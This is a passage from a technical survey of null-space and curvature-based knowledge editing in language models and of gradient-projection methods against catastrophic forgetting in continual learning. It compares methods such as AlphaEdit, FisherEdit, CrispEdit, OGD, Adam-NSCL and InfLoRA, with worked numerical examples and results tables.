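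When Yang and colleagues then switched the projector off, efficacy, generalisation and specificity barely changed over most of the range of settings they tried. The penalty on the size of the update mattered much more. With a penalty weight of 0.00001, updates grew by many orders of magnitude during editing and performance collapsed, but with a weight of 0.001 or more, updates stayed bounded.

Once the penalty is strong enough to prevent this runaway growth, its exact strength matters little. The average of the three scores varied by only 0.4 to 1.6 points, depending on the model, across penalty weights from 0.001 to 1.

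One comparison suggests that the projector helps somewhat. At a weight of 0.001, AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama 3 was 75.0%. A separate run with a uniform size penalty of the same weight and no projector reached 72.2%, with similar efficacy and generalisation. The 2.8-point difference is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.3 points across repeated AlphaEdit runs.

Lowering the cutoff makes the projector remove more directions. This protects other facts better, so specificity rises, but efficacy and generalisation fall sharply because the new facts' keys lie partly along the removed directions.

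These experiments involved at most 1,000 edits in batches of 100, well below the range in which AlphaEdit breaks down. They show that the projector contributes little early on, but not how much it contributes later. Liu and colleagues found that after 5,000 edits, MEMIT, which has no projector, did better than AlphaEdit on Llama 3 and Qwen3 but worse on GPT-J.

### Penalising leakage and protecting earlier edits

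One of BetaEdit's two changes to AlphaEdit is to add back a penalty on the remaining leakage, λ₁‖DPK₀‖², while keeping the projection. In the earlier example, λ₁ = 1,000 would raise the penalty on a change along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01 from 10d² to 20d². This would reduce d, and with it the leakage, from 0.143 to 0.083. In tests, Llama 3 collapsed by 5,000 edits when λ₁ was 0 or 10, and setting λ₁ to 10,000 prevented new facts from being written properly.

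BetaEdit also extends the projection to earlier edits. Every 1,000 edits, it adds the keys of all edited facts to the matrix of protected keys and recomputes the projector. AlphaEdit only penalises changes to earlier edits and never updates its projector.

Protecting earlier edits also helps to preserve general abilities, because the weights move less from their original values. Suppose three edits share one direction, and each has a key of length 1 and needs a change of 1. With a size penalty of weight 1 and no term for earlier edits, each update has length 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the three add up to 1.5. With a term for earlier edits, the updates have lengths 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to about 1.08.

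Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that no two updates point in opposing directions. In Llama 3, editing with the term for earlier edits had an efficacy of 95.6% after 2,000 edits, but collapsed completely without it.

Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced efficacy on Llama 3 to zero after 5,000 edits, on both CounterFact and zsRE. The zsRE result is puzzling because plain AlphaEdit, which has neither change, still reached 84.2% there. The ablation therefore does not cleanly separate the contributions of the two changes. Other evidence supports extending the projection to cover earlier edits, however. When Liu and colleagues added such a projection to MEMIT and two related methods, all three remained effective over 10,000 edits.

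REVIVE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, protects directions of the weight matrix W instead of directions found from sampled keys. The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each of which maps the input direction vᵢ to the output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. REVIVE removes every part of an update that reads from or writes to the directions with the largest σᵢ. For example, if only the first coordinate is protected, for both input and output, an update with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) becomes one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 4).

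Adding REVIVE to AlphaEdit raised generalisation from 56.9% to 90.1% and specificity from 52.3% to 60.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. Specificity was still far below the unedited model's 89.7%, so protecting the strongest directions, as REVIVE does, does not preserve all neighbouring facts. REVIVE also limited weight growth. Over 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the norm of one layer's weight matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone, but only to 163 with REVIVE added.

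*LOKI* (2026) also works without stored knowledge samples, using the null space of the model's weights instead. It chooses the layer to edit for each fact separately, and the paper reports gains of up to 14% over existing methods.

### Edits that share a token

Null-space editing protects earlier edits much less well when many edits use similar keys. AlphaEdit and BetaEdit normally take the key from the last token of the subject, which differs from fact to fact in the standard datasets. Liu and colleagues tested taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead. That token is often a common word such as "is", so different edits can have very similar keys.

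In Llama 3, efficacy after 300 edits was 96.8% when the key came from the subject token but 54.7% when it came from the last token, even with the term for earlier edits. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 95.6% with subject tokens and zero with last tokens. Qwen3 and GPT-J also collapsed by 2,000 edits with last tokens.

A matrix cannot be edited to return unrelated values for nearly identical keys without a large update. Suppose two keys are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and an edit must change the second key's value by 1 without changing the first's. The matrix then needs an update of (0, 10), which also changes the value for (0, 1) by 10. Protecting the first fact exactly therefore risks large changes to the values for other keys.

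Liu and colleagues expect similar problems when several edits concern the same subject, or when prompts are long and mention several subjects. For example, correcting a person's employer, address and job title would cause the first problem, because all three edits could use the same key.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

Yang and colleagues drop the projection altogether. Their method, FisherEdit, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight and makes changes to sensitive weights more expensive. It minimises

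‖DK₁ − R‖² + ‖DKₚ‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ².

As in AlphaEdit, the first term writes the new facts and the second protects earlier edits. Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to one weight, computed on 1,000 MMLU questions before editing. It approximates an entry of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much small changes to the weights alter the predicted probabilities.

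Suppose the new key is (1, 1), the required change is 1, λ is 1, and the two weights have F values of 9 and 1. The best update is about (0.05, 0.47), so almost all of the change goes to the less sensitive weight. If both F values were 1, the update would be about (0.33, 0.33). The method allows every weight to change and is designed to concentrate the change where it does the least harm, rather than to make the update orthogonal to particular directions.

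After about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, FisherEdit's specificity was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit at its published setting. Most of this advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random orders of the edits, where specificity averaged 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit. The gain in generalisation was more reliable, with averages of 92.7% for FisherEdit and 90.2% for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit also cut the time to prepare the protection from 10.8 hours to 18 minutes. However, it needs more resources as edited facts accumulate, and Yang and colleagues leave much longer sequences to future work.

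### Null spaces based on curvature

Ikram and colleagues keep the idea of a null space but define it by the effect on the model's predictions. Let d be the change to the weights, written as one long vector. For small changes, their measure of lost capability is approximately

½dᵀGd, where G is the average of JᵀHJ.

J is the rate at which the model's outputs change with the weights, and H is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. A change d with Gd = 0 has no effect to second order.

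Every change that AlphaEdit would allow with an exact null space also satisfies this condition. If D maps all protected keys to zero, the layer's outputs for those keys do not change, so Jd = 0 and therefore Gd = 0. The reverse is not true. Suppose an edited layer produces two numbers and later layers do not use the second. An edit that changes only the second number is harmless, but AlphaEdit would reject it if that number changed for a protected key.

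The larger null space gives more room for edits but a weaker guarantee. Zero curvature protects the outputs only near the original weights, while the condition DK₀ = 0 protects them however large the edit is.

G is too large to compute for a language model, so CrispEdit approximates it for each layer with two smaller matrices. One describes how strongly protected inputs use each input direction, and the other describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each output direction. Multiplying an eigenvalue of one by an eigenvalue of the other gives the curvature for the corresponding pair of directions.

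For example, suppose the input eigenvalues are 4 and 0.1, and the output eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. The four products are 4, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.001. With a cutoff of 0.05, CrispEdit allows changes for the pairs with products 0.04 and 0.001. The first of these pairs uses the input direction with eigenvalue 4, but its output direction hardly affects the predictions. Applying the same cutoff to the input eigenvalues alone would allow no edit.

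CrispEdit trains the edited layers on the new facts by gradient descent and removes the high-curvature part of each step. Ikram and colleagues compared it with AlphaEdit on 3,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The models wrote their answers freely, with or without a question-and-answer context, and another language model judged them. The last row shows a version that receives the edits in successive batches. Scores are in percent.

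| Method | Edited facts, with context | Edited facts, without context | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| CrispEdit, in batches | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

CrispEdit preserved general abilities much better, but models edited with AlphaEdit recalled more of the edited facts without the context. The gap in recall was larger on WikiBigEdit, another dataset, where models recalled 73.9% of the facts without context after AlphaEdit and 28.4% after CrispEdit.

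CrispEdit needed data from only 100 examples to keep general abilities nearly intact, while training without any projection damaged them badly. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues removed AlphaEdit's default projector, it made little difference. A projection can therefore protect general abilities when it removes the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive.

### Merging edits from several parties

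Combining null-space edits can also remove their protection. Sugawara and Okada consider several hospitals that want to correct medical facts in a shared model without exchanging their lists of edits. Each hospital computes its own AlphaEdit update, and a server merges the updates.

Adding or averaging several parties' updates would keep the result inside the null space, but it writes facts poorly. When ten parties each edited 500 facts in GPT-2 XL, averaging gave an efficacy of 31.2% and adding gave 51.2%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all 5,000 edits.

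CollabEdit merges edits from several parties by multiplying each party's update by a matrix that depends on the keys that party edited, then adding the results. This works for MEMIT but can push AlphaEdit's updates out of the null space. Suppose the protected key is (1, 0), and two parties compute the updates (0, 1) and (0, 3), which both leave the key's value unchanged. If the first party's matrix has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), and the second's has rows (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.5), the weighted updates are (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.6, 1.5). Their sum is (−0.4, 2), which changes the protected key's value by −0.4.

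In the GPT-2 XL experiment, the part of the merged update outside the null space had 14% of the update's length. Efficacy was 79.7%, 17.4 points lower than with one party, and specificity fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. The damage grew with the number of parties.

FedAlphaEdit changes the merging rule to match AlphaEdit's formula. Each party sends its update Dᵢ and the matrix PAᵢP, where Aᵢ is the sum of kkᵀ over that party's edited keys. With β as the weight of the size penalty, the server computes

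D = [Σ Dᵢ(PAᵢP + βI)](Σ PAᵢP + βI)⁻¹.

The first bracket undoes the division in each party's own solution, and the last factor divides once for all parties together. For example, suppose the null space has one dimension and β = 1. One party has a key of 2 and needs a change of 5, so its update is 10/(4 + 1) = 2. Another has a key of 1 and needs a change of 3, so its update is 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5. The server multiplies each update by its own divisor, which gives 2 × 5 = 10 and 1.5 × 2 = 3, then divides the sum by 4 + 1 + 1 to get 13/6. One party with both facts would compute the same update, (10 + 3)/(4 + 1 + 1).

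Sugawara and Okada prove that this equality holds whenever each party computes its update once and all parties use the same projector and model state. In GPT-2 XL, FedAlphaEdit raised efficacy to 94.7% and specificity to 66.4%, and the merged update stayed inside the approximate null space to within numerical precision. Sugawara and Okada attribute the remaining 2.4-point efficacy gap to editing several layers, because each party's changes to lower layers alter the keys in higher ones. When they edited only one layer, the gap was at most 0.1 points.

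The merged edit still has the leakage from AlphaEdit's approximate null space. Keeping the lists of edits separate does not guarantee privacy, because if a party edits only a few facts, the server can recover the directions of those facts' projected keys from PAᵢP.

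## Projecting gradients in continual learning

AlphaEdit's null-space condition comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence and can no longer use the data from earlier ones. Ordinary training then causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the network gets much worse at old tasks although it could have learned all of them together. Farajtabar and colleagues measured this on Permuted MNIST, a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After a small network had learned five tasks in turn, its accuracy on the first was 60.6%, compared with 93.2% for a network that kept training on the earlier data as well.

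Gradient projection methods are meant to prevent forgetting by removing part of each training step. One kind protects the network's outputs on old examples, and the other protects each layer's response to its old inputs.

### Protecting outputs

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, is of the first kind. At the end of each task, it computes the gradients of the network's outputs on some of that task's examples. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns these into orthogonal unit vectors v₁, v₂, and so on. When the next task's loss has the gradient g, OGD steps along

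g̃ = g − Σ (g·vᵢ)vᵢ

instead. For example, if the only stored vector is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, 1), their dot product is 2 and g̃ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of g̃ and g always equals the squared length of g̃, here 1, so a small enough step still reduces the new task's loss unless nothing of g is left.

Full protection requires storing a gradient for every class of every example, because the network has one logit per class. Farajtabar and colleagues kept only the gradient of the correct class's logit, for 200 examples per task. OGD still needs a lot of memory. Their network has about 90,000 weights, so these gradients contain 18 million numbers, over a hundred times as many as the 200 example images. For a large language model, 200 gradients would take up as much memory as 200 copies of the model.

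OGD stores gradients of logits because gradients of the loss shrink as a network learns. The loss gradient weights each logit's gradient by the error in that class's probability. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the weight on its logit is only −0.01. An average of loss gradients therefore mostly reflects the examples the network got wrong.

The table shows the 2019 results on Permuted MNIST as percentage accuracy after all five tasks. EWC penalises changes to weights that were important for old tasks. A-GEM stores old examples and uses their current loss gradients to correct each step.

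| Method | First task | Last task | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 93.0 | 80.6 |
| OGD | 79.5 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Training on all data so far | 93.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 |

OGD greatly reduced forgetting, but performance on the first task still ended almost 14 points below joint training. Larger learning rates made OGD worse, as expected, since its condition holds only for small steps.

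### Protecting each layer's inputs

Methods of the second kind work on one weight matrix at a time. If the columns of B are orthogonal unit vectors that span the inputs this matrix received on old tasks, and G is the matrix's gradient on the new task, the update uses

G̃ = G − GBBᵀ.

Suppose the only old input is (1, 1, 0) and one row of G is (3, 1, 2). The projection removes (2, 2, 0) and leaves (1, −1, 2), whose dot product with the old input is zero. The layer's output for that input therefore stays the same however large the step is.

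*Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies OWM (orthogonal weights modification), from 2019, as the first method to modify gradients with projection matrices. Two methods from 2021 find the protected directions differently. Gradient projection memory (GPM) collects a layer's inputs at the end of each task, extracts their main directions and adds these to B. Adam-NSCL keeps a running covariance matrix of the inputs from all tasks and confines updates to the directions with the smallest singular values.

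These methods need only a limited amount of memory, because a layer with n inputs has at most n directions to protect. For the small network above, B would never exceed about 635,000 numbers over all layers, however many tasks there were. In its original tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Adam-NSCL reached an average accuracy of 73.8% after ten tasks and lost 1.6 points on earlier tasks. With twenty tasks, it reached 76.0% and lost 3.7 points.

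In a network with a single linear output w·x, the two kinds of projection are the same, because the gradient of the output with respect to w is the input x. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) proves that OGD then solves every task in a sequence of linear regressions, provided that some set of weights solves them all. Suppose the first task requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 0), and training finds w = (2, 0). The second task requires 5 for (1, 1). Plain gradient descent moves w along (1, 1) to (3.5, 1.5), which changes the first output from 2 to 3.5. OGD moves w along (0, 1) to (2, 3), which gives the required output for both tasks.

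They also prove that no learner can guarantee this with less information about the old tasks than the set of all weight settings that solve them. In linear regression, one solution and a basis for the remaining free directions are enough to describe that set. A deep network has no such compact description, so practical methods have to approximate it.

### When a network is linear in its weights

The theorem by Bennani and colleagues that OGD causes no forgetting on stored examples holds in what is called the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights:

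f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting point and the gradient never changes. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. It determines how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. OGD removes the stored gradients from every step, so steps on new examples have no effect on the stored ones.

Bennani and colleagues built OGD+ to measure how much outdated gradients harm OGD in narrower networks. OGD+ also stores old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task. The table shows the average number of accuracy points lost on earlier tasks. Rotated MNIST turns the digits a further 5 degrees with each task, and CUB200 is a set of bird photographs.

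| Benchmark | Tasks | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 15 | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 15 | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 10 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Fresh gradients helped only on the two MNIST benchmarks, where the network has few weights for the amount of data. Bennani and colleagues conclude that the gradients hardly changed on the other two. But the network still lost 13 to 22 points on those two, so outdated gradients can't be the main cause of the loss. A likelier cause is that the theorem covers only stored examples, while the benchmarks measure accuracy on new images.

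### How overlap between tasks causes forgetting

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derive the amount of forgetting in the linear regime, including when memory is limited. They measure it as the squared change in the outputs on the old task. With plain training on one later task, the change in those outputs is at most the product of three numbers:

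- the largest singular value of the old task's gradients, which is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter the old outputs;
- the cosine of the smallest angle between the space spanned by the old gradients and the space spanned by the new ones;
- the length of the weight change needed to learn the new task.

Suppose the old task has one example, with gradient (2, 0), and the new task has one example, with gradient (0.6, 0.8). The output on the new example must rise by 1. The smallest weight change that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8), and it raises the old output by 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. If the network already gave the right answer on the new example, the weights would not change and the network would forget nothing, however much the two gradients overlapped.

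OGD would use (0, 1.25) instead, which does not change the old output but is 25% longer. If the cosine between the two gradients were 0.99, the projected change would have to be seven times as long as the unprojected one. In a real network, such a long step can leave the region where the linear approximation holds, so overlap can cause forgetting even when the projection is exact.

Doan and colleagues also address the limited memory. Their variant, PCA-OGD, computes gradients for more examples and stores only the main directions among them. How much it leaves unprotected depends on the first singular value it omits. On Rotated MNIST, where the tasks are similar, 200 directions captured 90.7% of the gradients' variance, and PCA-OGD with 100 directions did about as well as OGD with 200 gradients. Forgetting over the whole sequence fell from 16.5 points with OGD to 11.7 with PCA-OGD. On Permuted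 MNIST, whose tasks share no such structure, it fell only from 9.7 to 9.1. A truncated subspace works well when the omitted singular values are small, which the method does not ensure.

### Forgetting along directions of high curvature

A study from October 2025 changes the explanation of why projection helps. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on one task and then on another, with no protection, and examined how the second task raised the first task's loss. They used three pairs of tasks:

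- **Two groups of CIFAR-100 classes**, with a ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a small MLP-Mixer.
- **MNIST digits, then the same digits after a random rotation** of the 784-dimensional pixel vectors, with linear networks of different depths.
- **CIFAR-100 images, then the sentiment of English sentences**, with the transformer and the Mixer.

In a Taylor approximation of the loss on the old task, the first-order term, which comes from the gradient of that loss, explained little of the actual rise in loss and sometimes predicted a decrease. The first- and second-order terms together explained much of the rise, especially early in training. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

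The new task's updates harmed the old task far more than random changes of the same length would have. Peng and colleagues measured this by dividing the second-order damage from an update by the average second-order damage from a random change of equal length. In their networks, the ratio was around 1,000. Nearly 10% of an update's squared length lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss curves most sharply. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its old loss has a curvature of 10 along one direction and 0 along all others. A random change of length 1 raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.001 = 0.005 on average. A change of the same length with 10% of its squared length along the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the ratio is 100.

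Similarity between the tasks can't fully explain this, since it also happened between images and sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights left over from the old task, which pass on a few directions strongly and most others weakly. Suppose the second layer of a linear network multiplies its two inputs, the hidden values, by 3 and 0.1. If the new task has an error of 1 on both outputs, backpropagation multiplies them by the same weights, so the first layer's gradient is 30 times larger for the first hidden value than for the second. The second layer then multiplies the resulting change in the first value by 3 again. Training on the new task therefore makes its largest changes to the hidden values that most affect the old outputs.

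The effect requires at least two layers. For linear networks with n inputs, L layers of size n × n and old labels that depend on only r directions, the lower bound on the ratio is about Ln/(2r) when L is at least 2. With 784 pixels, ten classes and two layers, the bound is 2 × 784/20, or about 78. With one layer, the ratio was minimal and did not depend on r. The proof assumes linear networks and randomly rotated data, and covers only the first step of the new task. The measurements on nonlinear networks are stronger evidence that the effect matters in practice.

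### Why projection helps

If the old loss gradient contributes so little, projection can't work by avoiding it. Peng and colleagues argue that projection helps mainly by steering updates away from directions of high curvature. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Adam-NSCL reduced the ratio from about 1,000 to about 100 while hardly changing the length of the updates.

The same argument explains why it matters that OGD stores gradients of outputs rather than of the loss. Take the squared error ½(f − y)² on an example that the network has learned perfectly, so that f = y. The loss gradient is zero, so every weight change is orthogonal to it. But a weight change d still raises the loss by about ½(v·d)², where v is the gradient of f. OGD removes this second-order increase by requiring v·d = 0. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient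 Projection* that projecting against loss gradients removes only the first-order part of forgetting.

A ratio of 100 still leaves considerable forgetting. Peng and colleagues attribute it to backpropagation, which existing methods leave alone. The problem is worst in the first layers, whose inputs vary along so many directions that there is little null space to use. Their remedy, backGP, adds a second projection:

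G̃ = P_out G P_in.

P_in is the usual projection away from old inputs. P_out removes changes to the layer outputs that the old loss was most sensitive to. If the null space of the inputs were exact, P_out would add no protection on those inputs. It limits the damage when P_in doesn't fully remove the update's effect on them.

The table shows results in percent for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network, trained from scratch on twenty CIFAR-100 tasks. Spectral regularisation keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, so they scale inputs about equally in all directions.

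| Method | Final average accuracy | Accuracy just after learning each task | Points lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam-NSCL | 76.0 | 89.3 | 14.0 |
| with spectral regularisation | 82.9 | 93.1 | 10.7 |
| with backGP as well | 90.3 | 91.2 | 0.9 |
| GPM | 70.0 | 88.1 | 18.1 |
| with spectral regularisation | 77.6 | 92.5 | 14.9 |
| with backGP as well | 89.8 | 90.1 | 0.4 |

On average across all the paper's benchmarks, backGP alone reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9. The larger figures in the abstract, 10.8 and 12.7, include the effect of spectral regularisation.

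Adam-NSCL lost 14 points of accuracy here but only 3.7 on twenty CIFAR-100 tasks in 2021. The 2021 network also learned less, reaching about 79% accuracy just after training on each task, compared with 89% for ConvNeXt. Forgetting in early results may therefore have been low partly because the networks changed little.

These figures also depend on freezing everything that the projection could not protect. After the first task, Peng and colleagues froze all biases, normalisation parameters, and layers with fewer than 64 inputs or outputs. They also froze one linear layer in each ConvNeXt block, because the existing methods otherwise suffered catastrophic forgetting.

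### Optimisers that undo the projection

Most networks are trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This can rotate a projected gradient back towards the protected directions. In the earlier example, the projected row (1, −1, 2) was orthogonal to the old input (1, 1, 0). If the optimiser divides its entries by 2, 0.5 and 1, the update becomes (0.5, −2, 2), whose dot product with the old input is −1.5. Adam-NSCL (2021) solves this by projecting the optimiser's update instead of the gradient.

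In *PMOPD*, Liu and Zheng (2026) measured how much this matters in language models. In September 2026 they trained one student model in alternating blocks to imitate three specialised teachers, one each for mathematics, reasoning and code. After each block, PMOPD computes the total change in each weight matrix and stores the 16 main input directions of that change. In later blocks, it removes these directions from the gradient and again from the Adafactor optimiser's update. The table gives test scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

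| Projection | Mathematics | Reasoning | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 63.9 |
| Gradient only | 67.1 | 73.9 | 57.7 | 66.2 |
| Gradient and final update | 67.8 | 73.5 | 59.7 | 67.0 |

The first projection accounts for most of the gain. The second raised the average score by 0.75 points, mostly because the model solved six more of the 300 coding test problems. Liu and Zheng report the full method's average over three runs but not the spread, so the size of the second projection's effect is uncertain.

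The stored directions summarise how the weights changed and may not cover all the inputs that the old task uses. PMOPD therefore does not guarantee that old behaviour is preserved, even with both projections.

The optimiser *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) projects a second time just before changing the weights, which makes the projected update exactly orthogonal to the stored directions. But its update rule also allows weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, including along protected directions. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.001%, ten thousand steps shrink them by about 10%. Exact protection requires turning weight decay off or projecting it too.

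### The cost to new learning

Projection reduces plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, especially when the tasks overlap. Singh and colleagues trained a network on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks. With OGD, final accuracy was 99.9% on the first task but only 42.7% on the last. Plain training reached 67.4% on the first and 91.0% on the last, and averaged 75.7% over the five tasks, compared with 68.0% for OGD.

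The loss isn't always this severe. Doan and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 96.1% for OGD on their version of Split MNIST, but plain training reached 95.1%, so there was little forgetting for OGD to prevent.

Liu and Zheng measured how much of a new task's gradient PMOPD removed in language models. After training on mathematics, it removed a component with 37% of the length of the reasoning gradient. After training on reasoning, it removed only 18% of the code gradient. The tasks' main directions overlapped far more than chance would predict. The overlap scored 0.13 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Liu and Zheng describe as low, but two random sets of 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.004.

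Task order also mattered. Over a single cycle, the average score ranged from 62.8 to 65.8 across the six possible orders. Liu and Zheng recommend starting with the tasks that conflict least with the others, and that order scored highest. But the exact reverse came third with 65.0, so the conflict scores are a weak guide to choosing an order.

Several methods relax the constraint to recover plasticity. TRGP, from 2022, lets a new task reuse the protected directions of related old tasks, but stores a separate scaling of these directions for each task. The network preserves its old behaviour by switching to the stored scaling when it returns to an old task. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the extra parameters came to around 50 times the size of the original network after 20 tasks. Their method, ROGO, keeps the network at a fixed size. It finds the protected directions closest to the new task's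 gradients and allows updates along them, with a penalty on large changes. Old tasks therefore lose exact protection in the directions where the new task would benefit most from changing the weights.

SFAO, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and finds the highest cosine similarity. If this is above an upper threshold, SFAO takes the step unchanged. If it is below a lower threshold, SFAO skips the step. Otherwise, it projects the gradient. On Split MNIST, SFAO raised average accuracy to 80.5%, but synaptic intelligence, an older method that penalises changes to important weights, reached 97.0%. On Permuted MNIST, SFAO averaged 79.4%, slightly below plain training at 80.3%.

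SFAO can accept a step that agrees with one old task but conflicts with another, because its rule checks the highest cosine between the new gradient and the stored ones. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the new one is (1, 0). The highest cosine is 1, so SFAO accepts the step, although it raises the second old task's loss. SFAO would have to check the lowest cosine to ensure that accepted steps are safe with respect to the sampled gradients, as Singh and colleagues argue they are.

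PMOPD goes through its three teachers in sequence and repeats this cycle four times. It relaxes the constraint by emptying its memory at the start of each cycle, so protected directions never accumulate beyond one cycle. With the same amount of data, four cycles gave an average score of 67.0, compared with 65.8 for one cycle and 65.4 for ten. More cycles meant shorter blocks, in which the estimates of each task's main directions were less consistent.

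FOGO has two forms of memory. The stricter form protects at most half of the directions in each layer, leaving the rest free for new tasks. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 70.7% for GPM, using about the same amount of memory. The gap is about as large as the variation between FOGO's runs. The looser form stores a small number of typical update directions in compressed form and corrects an update only when it overlaps with one of them by more than a set tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues used this form to fine-tune the adapters of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on ten types of question in turn. Total forgetting fell from 18.1 points with the standard optimiser AdamW to 7.1, and average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 62.5%.

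## Orthogonal adapters and rotations in fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two trained matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. The adapter computes the dot product of the layer's input with each of the r rows of A, and B maps the r results to a change in the output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training.

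Researchers use "orthogonal" for three different things in this setting:

- **Separate subspaces.** A method trains each new adapter to be orthogonal to earlier adapters or to the inputs of earlier tasks.
- **Orthogonal merging.** A method takes finished adapters and makes their weights or outputs orthogonal to each other before adding them up.
- **Orthogonal fine-tuning.** A method multiplies W by a rotation instead of adding BA.

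Of these, only orthogonality to the earlier inputs gives the guarantee of null-space editing, that a protected input produces exactly the same output.

### Orthogonal adapters can still respond to old inputs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA. It trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones and adds a penalty that pushes B₁ᵀB₂ towards zero. The columns of B are the directions in which an adapter changes the output, so the penalty makes different adapters change the output in orthogonal directions. (Some papers swap the letters A and B. Here, A always reads the input.)

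For an old task's input h, the new adapter adds B₂A₂h to the output. If B₁ᵀB₂ = 0, the addition leaves the output's component along every column of B₁ unchanged, much as orthogonal steering does, but the rest of the output can change.

Making A₁ and A₂ orthogonal too doesn't prevent interference, because A₂ can be orthogonal to A₁ without being orthogonal to the old task's inputs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Attentional Mixture of LoRAs for Language Model Continual Learning*, give an example that amounts to two adapters of rank 1. The first has A₁ = (1, 0) and changes only the first output entry. The second has A₂ = (0, 1) and changes only the second. Ignoring W, the first adapter turns the old task's input (1, −1) into (1, 0), while both adapters together turn it into (1, −1). If the next layer takes an output (x₁, x₂) and scores two classes as x₁ + x₂ and −x₂, adding the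 second adapter changes the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model predicts the wrong class.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that an adapter captures the gradients of its task, so that an update orthogonal to the adapter is also orthogonal to those gradients. The algebra partly supports this. Let δ be the gradient of the old loss with respect to the layer's output. A gradient step on B₁ adds a multiple of δ(A₁h)ᵀ, so the columns of B₁ are combinations of these gradients. The new adapter changes the old loss by about δ·(B₂A₂h), which is zero if δ lies in the span of B₁'s columns, because the columns of B₂ are orthogonal to them. But an adapter of rank 8 can span only eight directions, and the argument covers only the first-order change in the loss.

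Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, make the new adapter ignore old inputs instead. For each layer, InfLoRA proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the new task's inputs to the layer.
2. Subtract their components along the stored main input directions of earlier tasks.
3. Use the r main directions of what remains as the rows of A₂.
4. Freeze A₂ and train only B₂.

Suppose all old inputs are multiples of (1, 0, 0), and the new ones are (3, 2, 0) and (1, 4, 0). Subtracting the new inputs' components along (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 0), so A₂ = (0, 1, 0). Then A₂h = 0 for every old input h, so B₂A₂h = 0 whatever B₂ becomes.

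Liang and Li prove that training B₂ in this way is equivalent to training W within the span of A₂'s rows. A step on W would change the layer's weights by −αδhᵀ, where α is the learning rate, while a step on B₂ changes them by −αδhᵀA₂ᵀA₂. This is gradient projection with a smaller set of permitted directions, and it also protects only the main directions of the old inputs.

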